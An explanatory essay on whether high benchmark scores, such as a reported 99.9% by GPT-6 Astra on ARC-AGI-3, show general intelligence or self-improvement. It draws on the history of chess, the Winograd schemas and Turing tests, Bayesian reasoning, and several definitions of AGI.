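# Whether solving a benchmark shows general intelligence or self-improvement

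## What is inferred from a benchmark score

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, an AI model that scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning made up of small games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he ended a briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). ARC Prize, the foundation that makes the test, praised the result but declined to call the model AGI (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

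AGI has no agreed definition, but most versions describe a system that matches people across most or all mental tasks. Some people go further than Brockman did and expect such a system to improve itself, with each improvement making it better at producing the next. A test score can be the starting point for concluding that a system is AGI or that it will improve itself, but either conclusion needs a good deal of further argument.

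*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro et al., 2025) notes that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, and that companies use them to judge what it can automate. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) lists policy and regulation among the uses of benchmarks, so a misread score can affect laws as well as release decisions and investments.

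### Benchmarks and scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. Each task has an input and a criterion for success. The task might be a physics question with one right option, or a faulty program that the system must repair so that it passes certain tests. A grader, usually software, compares the system's output with the criterion. The most common score is the percentage of tasks the system got right, so 300 correct answers out of 400 is 75%. Some benchmarks use other scoring rules, such as ARC-AGI-3, which also takes into account how many moves the system needed compared with people.

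*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two things a benchmark score can measure. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on exactly the questions in the set, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider population of similar questions. A pupil who spells 19 of 20 words correctly has a benchmark accuracy of 95%, but may do better or worse on words of that difficulty in general, because luck can strongly affect a score on only 20 words. Two AI models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Claims about a system's abilities require generalized accuracy, but testers often publish a plain average without specifying which of the two they mean.

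Language models also vary from one run to the next, so a score depends on how the benchmark counts success. A system that solves a certain kind of task in three runs out of four will pass about 98% of the time if it gets three tries and needs only one success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a stricter rule, under which all three tries must succeed and the same system passes about 42% of the time.

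A system may also get a question right because the answer was in its training data. Language models learn from enormous amounts of public text, which may well include a benchmark that anyone can download. Many benchmark makers therefore use held-out tasks, which they keep from developers so that nobody can train a system on them. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 that its makers hold back, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize does not accept scores on the public games as a valid measure of progress, because developers can tune their systems to those games. Developers in a NIST testing programme also do not see the test data in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Holding tasks back keeps those exact tasks out of training, but a developer who knows what they look like can still produce thousands of similar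 ones and train on those.

A benchmark score also depends on the software around the model. A language model takes in text or images and puts out text. To play a game, it needs a program, called a harness, that feeds it each new screen, stores its notes and carries out the moves it chooses. Anthropic points out that testers measure the harness and the model working together. The harness can have a large effect on the score. Astra scored 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness.

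Graders and task descriptions can distort a score too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. A researcher at the company then found several faults, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer began 96.124991. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

A benchmark counts as solved, or saturated, when the best systems score so near the top that it no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues require that the leading models be statistically indistinguishable and that their scores be close to the highest level observed on the benchmark. If the leaders' scores cluster at a lower level, perhaps a low one, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may still pull ahead. Their study measured saturation with an index based on how tightly the top five models cluster, and 29 of its 60 language benchmarks showed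 high or very high saturation. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to settle the point.

People also use "saturate" more loosely. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, but the next-best score in its table of results is 30.2%, so the test still separates systems very well. OpenAI meant that one system had come close to the maximum score, which is what matters for the argument about general intelligence.

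### What an abstract reasoning task looks like

The first two tests in the ARC-AGI series consist of puzzles on coloured grids. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes each task as a few pairs of grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours per grid. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to find that rule and apply it to a new grid.

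Here is a simple invented puzzle of this kind. In the first example, the input is a black grid with three horizontal blue bars, which are two, three and five cells long from top to bottom. The output is the same grid with the five-cell bar turned red.

At this point at least two rules fit. The longest bar might turn red, or the bottom one might. In the second example, the bars are six, one and four cells long, again from top to bottom, and the top bar is red in the output, so the rule depends on length rather than position.

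The new input has four upright blue bars, with lengths of two, four, seven and three cells. The solver must produce the complete output grid, with the seven-cell bar in red and every other cell unchanged. None of the examples had upright bars or four bars. These changes will make little difference to someone who has understood the rule as "the longest bar turns red", but someone who has learned only where red cells tended to appear will fail.

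Most people can do this at a glance. Real tasks in the series are often much harder, but this puzzle shares their important features. Factual knowledge is of little use because the rule cannot be looked up. The solver has only two examples to learn from, and cannot rely on having seen the rule before because the designers try to make every task different. A language model usually receives the grid as rows of numbers, with one number for each colour, which most people would find far less convenient.

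### The argument from the score to self-improvement

Written out in full, the reasoning that leads from a result like Astra's to self-improving AI has four lines:

1. The system scored near the top of the benchmark.
2. So it has the ability that gives the benchmark its name.
3. So it has general intelligence.
4. So it can improve itself, or soon will.

Line 1 is a measurement. It can be wrong, as the rejected 96.12 shows, but testers know how to check it. Each "so" is an inference, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

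**The first inference** is from the score to the ability the test is meant to measure. For the ARC-AGI tests, that ability is abstract reasoning on unfamiliar tasks, although the name also suggests general intelligence. Researchers who study testing use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended ability. For example, a child may do well on a reading test by guessing from the pictures instead of reading. To support the inference, one has to rule out similar shortcuts. It helps to know whether the system still succeeds when the tasks look different from anything in its training, whether it uses the intended rule to reach its answers, and how much of the work the harness did.

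**The second inference** is from that ability to general intelligence. Studying the test in detail will not settle it, because the missing evidence is about whether systems that do well on these puzzles also do well at unrelated things, such as running a project for a month or learning an unfamiliar trade. The answer also depends on how general intelligence is defined. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

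Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 does not show that it is AGI. Astra solved 96% of the levels in fewer moves than the median human tester, but this measures how efficiently it learns one family of games, while the definition of AGI covers any skill. ARC Prize makes much the same point about its own test, whose games have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the open-endedness of the real world. The inference is still understandable, because ARC Prize had earlier written, in a description of its interactive tests, that "we can declare the arrival of AGI" once an artificial system matches the learning efficiency of humans.

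**The third inference** goes from general intelligence to self-improvement. It requires evidence about AI research itself: how much of that work AI systems do, how well they do it, and whether the resulting systems are then better at doing more of it. Fried reported that, at the Astra launch, OpenAI said this was its first model for which other models had played a significant role in supervising the training. This is relevant evidence, but it does not by itself establish that progress has become faster. General intelligence alone would not establish this either, because human researchers have general intelligence and still have to wait for computers and experimental results. In September 2026, ARC Prize was still exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement.

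Doubts add up along a chain like this, even when each step looks fairly safe. If someone is 80% confident in each of the three inferences, given that the line before it is true, then the score gives them, by this route, only about 51% confidence in line 4 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Line 4 could still be true for other reasons. A system that was excellent at programming and running experiments but poor at much else might speed up AI development without having general intelligence in any strong sense. Rejecting the argument from benchmark scores therefore does not show that self-improvement is far away.

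### Proof, evidence and the removal of an obstacle

People who agree about the facts of a test result can still misunderstand each other, because "the score shows that the system is intelligent" may mean any of three claims that differ in strength.

The strongest claim is that a score proves the system is generally intelligent. This holds only if a system without general intelligence could not get that score. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a saturated benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this after Astra's result.

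A much weaker claim is that a system has passed a test that any AGI could pass. According to the technology news site The Decoder, François Chollet, who designed the series, argued before any model had done well on ARC-AGI-3 that a true AGI would eventually solve it, since ordinary people can. On this view, passing is necessary for being an AGI but not sufficient. Astra's pass therefore removed one good reason for saying that it was not AGI, but left any other reasons in place. ARC Prize's remark that Astra "clears this bar" is a claim of this sort.

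A score supports a conclusion, in the sense of making it more probable, if the score is more likely when the conclusion is true than when it is false. The strength of that support depends on how much more likely the score is. Suppose an observer gives a 10% chance that a system has general intelligence, and is sure that any such system would score near the top. The system then scores near the top. If only one in a hundred systems without general intelligence could have done so, the observer should now put the chance at about 92%. If nine in ten could have, perhaps after training on many similar puzzles, the chance rises only to about 11%.

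Both observers were right to raise their estimate after seeing the same score. They disagree about how easily a system without general intelligence could have achieved it, which the score does not measure. ARC Prize put its reading of Astra in this middle category when it called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization".

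## Tasks once thought to require general intelligence

Until a machine succeeds at a task, people can only guess how easily a system without general intelligence could do it. Some respected researchers wrongly expected that only a broadly intelligent machine could play chess at championship level, work out what certain pronouns refer to, or pass for a person in conversation, all of which machines have since done.

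### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first chess programs, suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have "general intelligence", and might turn down a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry. Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

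IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. It searched about 200 million move sequences a second, and its software scored positions and discarded unpromising lines. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be champion within ten years. He later said he had also been wrong about the method, because he had underestimated how much brute force would contribute.

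Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess. The computer scientist Davis, writing after an earlier match that Kasparov won, pointed out that it could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" or work out whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. The AI researcher Drew McDermott added that it could not recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won (McDermott 1997, *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*). These limits were not apparent from its moves. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov called a pawn sacrifice from the 1996 match "a wonderful and extremely human move".

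Before the 1997 match, Hofstadter gave up his 1979 prediction that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. "I used to think chess required thought," he said in a 1996 Spokesman-Review report, *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He now believed that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings. McDermott used the same comparison to argue that Deep Blue does think about chess, saying that to deny this is like denying that an aeroplane really flies. He was comparing thinking to flight itself, which can be achieved in different ways, whereas Hofstadter was comparing it to flapping, which is only one of those ways. Both agreed that Deep Blue was not generally intelligent, and that was enough to refute the 1979 prediction.

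People who play chess well use abilities that they also use elsewhere, such as planning and learning from books. Deep Blue's designers found a way for a machine to play well without any of these abilities, so it was a mistake to assume that a machine would have to play the way people do.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a language test meant to be harder to beat in this way. Its best-known question uses the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." The system has to say what is too large. If "small" replaces "large", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the original example.

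The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a crude rule such as "pick the nearest noun" will be right only half the time on average. People score about 95%. They seem to use everyday knowledge about sizes, containers, money or gratitude, and the designers hoped that a machine would need the same knowledge. They also believed that a machine with this knowledge would know much more and have some way of learning the rest. The inference from resolving pronouns to having general intelligence depended mostly on that belief, which the test did not check.

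*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how systems improved on the challenge. Six systems entered the only competition, in 2016, and the best scored 58% on a set of pronoun questions similar to the schemas. In May 2019 a system reached 72.5% on the main collection of schemas, and by November another had reached 90.1%. Both 2019 systems were language models trained on large amounts of text and then trained further on pronoun problems.

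Two of the challenge's creators co-wrote the paper, which concluded that success on the schemas is no surrogate for common sense, "let alone for intelligence". In 37 of the 273 sentences, word associations were enough to find the answer. One of these describes a tree that has crashed through a roof and asks what the speaker must get repaired. A model could choose the roof simply because texts mention repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. When other researchers corrected for flaws in the scoring, the questions and the training, the models' scores fell significantly. Models that chose the right noun often failed to pick the right explanation for it. These findings are about the systems that beat the challenge, and today's models are far more capable.

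Several people had expected this. In a 2011 email to Davis, Hofstadter predicted that "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" would solve the challenge without any understanding of language. The researcher Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when his system scored 72.5%.

### The Turing test

Levesque had offered his schemas as a replacement for the "imitation game", a test the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. In it, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to seem human. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably pick out the person. Turing argued that there would then be no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. He expected that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

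In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this three-party version with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through the website Prolific. In each game, a judge had five minutes to chat with a person and an AI system side by side, then chose which one was human. The analysis covered 1,023 games. Some of the models were prompted to act as an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and rarely writes more than five words. Others were told little more than to convince the judge that they were human. For comparison, the study included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

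The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the AI system for the human. Guessing would give 50%.

| AI system | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

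Judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person almost three times out of four, so it did more than pass. A year earlier, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported a weaker result in an easier format. Judges talked to only one partner at a time, and they took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of conversations and actual humans in 67%.

The judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their most common reasons for a verdict were about style, such as a typo. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a real person. Jones and Bergen concluded that the Turing test directly measures humanlikeness, and that intelligence alone is no longer enough to pass it.

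"Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" argues that superficial tricks could not explain the whole result, because the model had to seem more human than the real person in each game. It also counts a model's readiness to adopt a persona as part of its flexibility. But the persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without improving its reasoning, so most of that rise must have come from style.

Passing a test based on a five-minute chat did not mean that a model could do a person's job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that even the newest models had no robust way to learn the many small skills that a particular workplace demands. A new employee learns these from feedback and experience, and a short chat does not test that kind of learning.

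### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Saying that a task "requires" general intelligence means that anything that succeeds at it is generally intelligent, which makes success a sufficient condition. A single narrow system that succeeds refutes this claim, as Deep Blue did for chess when it beat Kasparov. A different claim is that success is a necessary condition, so that anything generally intelligent would succeed. A generally intelligent being that fails refutes that one. Beating Kasparov is not a necessary condition either, because people are generally intelligent and almost all of them would lose to him.

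Commentators have disagreed about whether passing the Turing test is necessary or sufficient for intelligence. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing regarded doing well as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since an intelligent machine might play the game badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the technologist Massimo Chiriatti took the opposite view, that passing is necessary but not sufficient. The 2025 results are a problem for the view that passing is necessary, because the people who played against GPT-4.5 with its persona lost 73% of their games, and those losses do not show that they lacked general intelligence.

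Saying that passing a test is sufficient for intelligence can mean that passing logically guarantees intelligence or, more weakly, that it does so in practice. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a creature, now known as Blockhead, that has a stored response for everything that could ever happen to it. It would pass any test of behaviour, yet Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. If such a creature is conceivable, passing does not logically guarantee intelligence. It may still do so in practice, because nobody could build Blockhead. McDermott calculated that a table covering just 50 conversational exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries, far more than the observable universe could hold.

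However, engineers have built systems that succeed without general intelligence and without a giant table. Deep Blue relied on search, and the systems that beat the Winograd challenge relied on patterns in text. Whether success is enough to show general intelligence in practice therefore depends on what engineers can build, and they may find a new method after everyone has agreed on the test.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2008) describes two attitudes that both seem well founded. Philosophers generally regard the Turing test as hopelessly flawed as a sufficient condition for intelligence, yet if a machine passed a full version, it would seem mere "orneriness" to deny that it was intelligent. The two attitudes are compatible if passing is strong evidence of intelligence but not proof.

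### What success and failure are worth as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a test result should make to someone's confidence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is generally intelligent, and that such a system would succeed at the task 95% of the time. Call any system without general intelligence "narrow", and suppose that narrow systems succeed 5% of the time. If the system succeeds, the probability that it is general is:

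(0.95 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.095 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 68%

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, 100 are general and 900 are narrow. If 95 of the general systems and 45 of the narrow ones succeed, general systems account for 95 of the 140 successes, or 68%. If half of the narrow systems succeed instead, general systems account for only 95 of 545 successes, or 17%.

The same method works for failures. Only 5 of the 100 general systems fail, so in both cases a system that fails is very probably narrow.

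| Narrow systems that succeed | Chance of being general after a success | Chance of being general after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 17% | 1.1% |

In the second row, failure is much more informative than success. Success multiplies the odds that the system is general by 1.9 (0.95 ÷ 0.50), while failure divides them by 10 (0.50 ÷ 0.05). In the first row, the two are equally informative, since success multiplies the odds by 19 and failure divides them by 19. Failure is more informative whenever general systems fail less often than narrow ones succeed, as long as neither rate is above one half. If general systems failed once in 1,000 attempts, a failure in the second row would divide the odds by 500, while a success would roughly double them.

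This is why failing a test can be good evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, even if passing is poor evidence that the system has it. However, failure is informative only if generally intelligent systems almost always pass. GPT-4.5 without its persona lost most of its games, but a very intelligent system could also lose by writing too formally or knowing too much.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's article lists features of a Turing test that affect how strong the evidence from a pass is, including the length of the conversations, the skill of the judges and the number of games. A narrow system might get through one short chat with an inexperienced judge, but is much less likely to get through many long ones with experts. But once a test is famous, engineers tend to build systems specifically to beat it, so a narrow system is more likely to pass than when the test was new.

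### Moving the goalposts

One complaint about this history is that critics say a task needs intelligence, then decide it never did once a machine can do it. People call this the "AI effect", or moving the goalposts. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" amount to "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

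An experiment by Santoro and Monin offers some evidence that people do retreat in this way. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each of 20 traits is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that machines seem to lack, such as personality and morality. The ratings were about being human rather than being intelligent, but people may shift what they count as intelligence in a similar way.

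The complaint is also right that it is a mistake to treat every success as worthless if general systems are more likely to succeed than narrow ones. In the weaker case above, one success raised the probability from 10% to only 17%, but successes on three independent tests of that kind would raise it to 43%. Chen and colleagues rely on this sort of accumulation. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they reject the idea of a single decisive test and instead consider increasingly demanding levels of evidence, starting with adequate conversation and then expert problem-solving. They conclude that leading language models already meet both.

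Marcus replies to them in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks does not in itself entail general intelligence. That is true, but he is answering a stronger claim than the one about accumulated evidence. A better objection is that the successes may not be independent. If one cause, such as training on enormous amounts of human writing, explains why a model passes all three tests, the second and third passes add much less evidence than calculated.

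Deciding that a test was too easy is ordinary learning when there is evidence for it besides the machine's success. Deep Blue could not explain checkmate, and the Winograd systems did worse when researchers repaired the questions. Both findings would have counted against the tests even for someone who wanted the machines to be intelligent. A critic who infers solely from a machine's success that the task did not require intelligence is reasoning in a circle, because under that rule nothing a machine did could count as evidence of intelligence.

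Patel's change of mind is an example of the better kind. He accepts that the complaint about moving goalposts is often fair, and admits that in 2020 a model like Google's Gemini 3 would have seemed certain to automate half of all knowledge work. It did not, and he concluded that such work involves more than he had realised. In that essay, his standard for AGI is the complete automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs, which a machine could visibly meet.

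Hofstadter's position in 1996 was harder to test. He had given up on chess and instead pointed to music and literature, which "require a soul" in the newspaper's paraphrase. No result could show whether a computer has a soul, although people can judge whether it has written good music.

Enthusiasts can also change the standard by narrowing the definition of general intelligence to fit whatever the latest system can do. A test maker who responds to a success with a harder test, as ARC Prize has done, should be able to say what the successful systems still lacked.

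It helps to decide what solving a benchmark would show before anyone knows the result. In 2012, when no machine could do much better than chance on the Winograd schemas, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier asked their designers whether a system's success would, by itself, convince them that it was intelligent. Anyone who answers "no" can already start saying what else the system would have to do.

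## What general intelligence means in these claims

Deciding in advance what a test result would show requires a definition of general intelligence, and people define it in many ways. In 2007, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed about 70 definitions of intelligence into one sentence. In 2019, Chollet noted in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that scientists still had no consensus on a definition.

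Five definitions matter most for claims about benchmarks. Two of them, Chollet's and Legg and Hutter's, treat intelligence as a quantity, so one system can have more of it than another. The other three, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a group led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, describe what a system must be able to do to count as AGI.

### Chollet: how efficiently a system learns

A person has to learn chess, but a program such as Deep Blue can get its skill from its designers. Chollet concluded that skill at a task does not demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range of tasks.

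He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", the rate at which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes this amount:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average of these amounts over a chosen set of tasks, with more weight on the more valuable ones. Chollet calls this set the scope. A different scope can give a different result, so a system is intelligent only relative to a particular scope.

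Skill is how well the system does after training. Chollet defined the other terms using the shortest computer program that could do the task well enough. Suppose this program is 1,000 bits long.

- Priors are the share of the program that the system has from the start. If its code and initial knowledge already supply 300 of the 1,000 bits, its priors are 0.3.
- Experience is the amount of relevant information that training gives the system, in the same units. Only information that is new to the system counts, so repeating a lesson it has already absorbed adds nothing.
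- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that would still be missing if one combined the system's starting knowledge with the simplest program that gets everything right in training. If that simple program also works in the test, the difficulty is zero.

Chollet illustrates the last of these terms with points on a line. The training points are −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits them is "true if greater than zero". This rule fails on the test point −0.1, which should be "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

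Two hypothetical systems both win 90% of new levels in a puzzle game. System A started with little knowledge of such games and practised on ten levels. System B's developers wrote some of the game's rules into it and trained it on 10,000 levels, so most of the new levels resemble one it has already seen.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.6 | 0.1 |
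| Priors | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Experience | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Contribution to intelligence | 1.8 | 0.1 |

System A scores 0.9 × 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 1.8, and System B scores 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.1. By this measure A is 18 times as intelligent as B on this task, although they would tie on a benchmark that measured only skill.

Nobody can calculate these terms exactly for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given job. Test designers can instead try to give every test-taker the same few examples of a task that needs little prior knowledge, as the ARC-AGI tests aim to do. *PotARCin* (2026) explains that in a single grid puzzle, the example grids are the experience and the rule is the skill.

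*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer reply to Chollet, expresses doubt that anyone can measure generalisation at all. That is a fair criticism of Chollet's exact formula, but comparing two systems doesn't require an exact measure. If both start with the same knowledge and see the same examples, the one that does better on new cases has generalised better. This comparison is hard to make in practice because language models from different companies start with different knowledge, and outsiders rarely know what was in the training data.

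Under this definition, a test result is good evidence if the tasks were new to both the system and its developers, and people have tried the same tasks with comparable information. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human. This amounts to applying Chollet's measure to everything people can learn and setting the pass mark at the human level.

### Legg and Hutter: success in every possible environment

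Legg and Hutter distilled 70 definitions of intelligence into the statement that it "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turned this into a formula that would apply equally to people, dogs, robots and chatbots. An IQ score would not work for machines, because it compares a person with a population, and the population of machines changes with every new model.

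In their framework an agent acts, and its environment responds with observations and a numerical reward. They chose rewards because a tester cannot assume that a machine understands instructions, just as nobody can explain a task to a rat. The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate.

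Each extra bit in an environment's program halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that earned the full reward only in the first would gain 0.125, while an agent that earned it only in the second would gain about 0.001.

Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports testing decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting matters because simulating a hospital or a company would take a very long program, so success there would add almost nothing to the total.

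The total is also impossible to compute. It has infinitely many terms, and each one depends on a shortest program that no general method can find. Confirming that a 500-bit program is the shortest one for some environment would require running every shorter program and checking its output. Some of those programs would run forever, and Turing proved that no method can always tell which ones, so a program that has run for a year without producing the right output might still produce it later.

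*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but never reach it. The paper's practical version samples random programs, uses them as environments and averages the agent's rewards. A high average over a large sample would be evidence of universal intelligence. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is weaker evidence, because its designers wrote the games by hand and kept only those that ordinary people could solve.

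Even an exact value would not show whether a system is AGI, because the formula sets no threshold for AGI. It also does not deduct anything for built-in knowledge or earlier training, so Systems A and B would get equal credit for the puzzle game if they earned equal rewards in it.

### OpenAI: economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is based on how well a system performs, regardless of how it learned. A company could meet it with a very inefficient learner by training the system separately for thousands of occupations.

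The charter does not specify a test, and anyone who designed one would have to decide how to measure "most." A system could outperform people in jobs that make up 60% of working hours but only 45% of wages, because those jobs pay badly. Those jobs are most of the work when measured by hours but not when measured by wages. The charter does not exclude physical jobs either, so nursing and building work presumably count.

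In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, questions why economic value should define general intelligence at all. She points out that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward.

Testing the claim directly would require comparing the system, working mostly on its own, with experienced workers on a representative sample of whole jobs. A puzzle score could support the claim only indirectly, if separate evidence showed that systems good at such puzzles are also good at jobs.

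OpenAI has not kept to one definition of AGI. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without specifying which humans or at what tasks. Information Age reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI "a very poorly defined" term. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles Altman published in April 2026 focus less on a future AGI and more on the present than OpenAI's charter did.

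### Google DeepMind: levels of performance and breadth

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for general intelligence instead of a single threshold. They rated a system's performance (how well it does compared with people) separately from its generality (the range of tasks on which it does that well).

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
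| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Any of these levels can be narrow or general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version of the scheme in which a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) classifies the Go-playing program AlphaGo as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" and general systems from around 2024 as only "Emerging AGI".

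The chatbots of 2024 already counted as AGI on this scale, but only at the lowest of its five levels. Moving up requires good results on most tasks, so a system at the 99th percentile in mathematics and programming is still only Competent if it does no better than the median skilled adult at most other things. A single benchmark can support at most a narrow rating, because a general rating requires percentile comparisons with skilled adults across a broad sample of tasks.

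The scheme does not say exactly how broad that sample has to be. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd calls the phrase "a wide range" of tasks vague. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel also criticised the scheme for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five degrees of breadth instead.

Google DeepMind has since worked on the missing test. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. They propose testing AI systems and a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school on private tasks for each faculty. Each system's profile would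 show the percentage of these adults it outperforms in each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues think a system that lags behind people in even one faculty would clearly not match the generality of human intelligence. They say even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample of people captures everything that humans can do. So far they have published profiles only for hypothetical systems. They found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

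### Hendrycks and colleagues: the abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. Most modern IQ tests follow this theory. The definition covers ten domains, each worth 10 points, and an AI that scores 100 counts as AGI.

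| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
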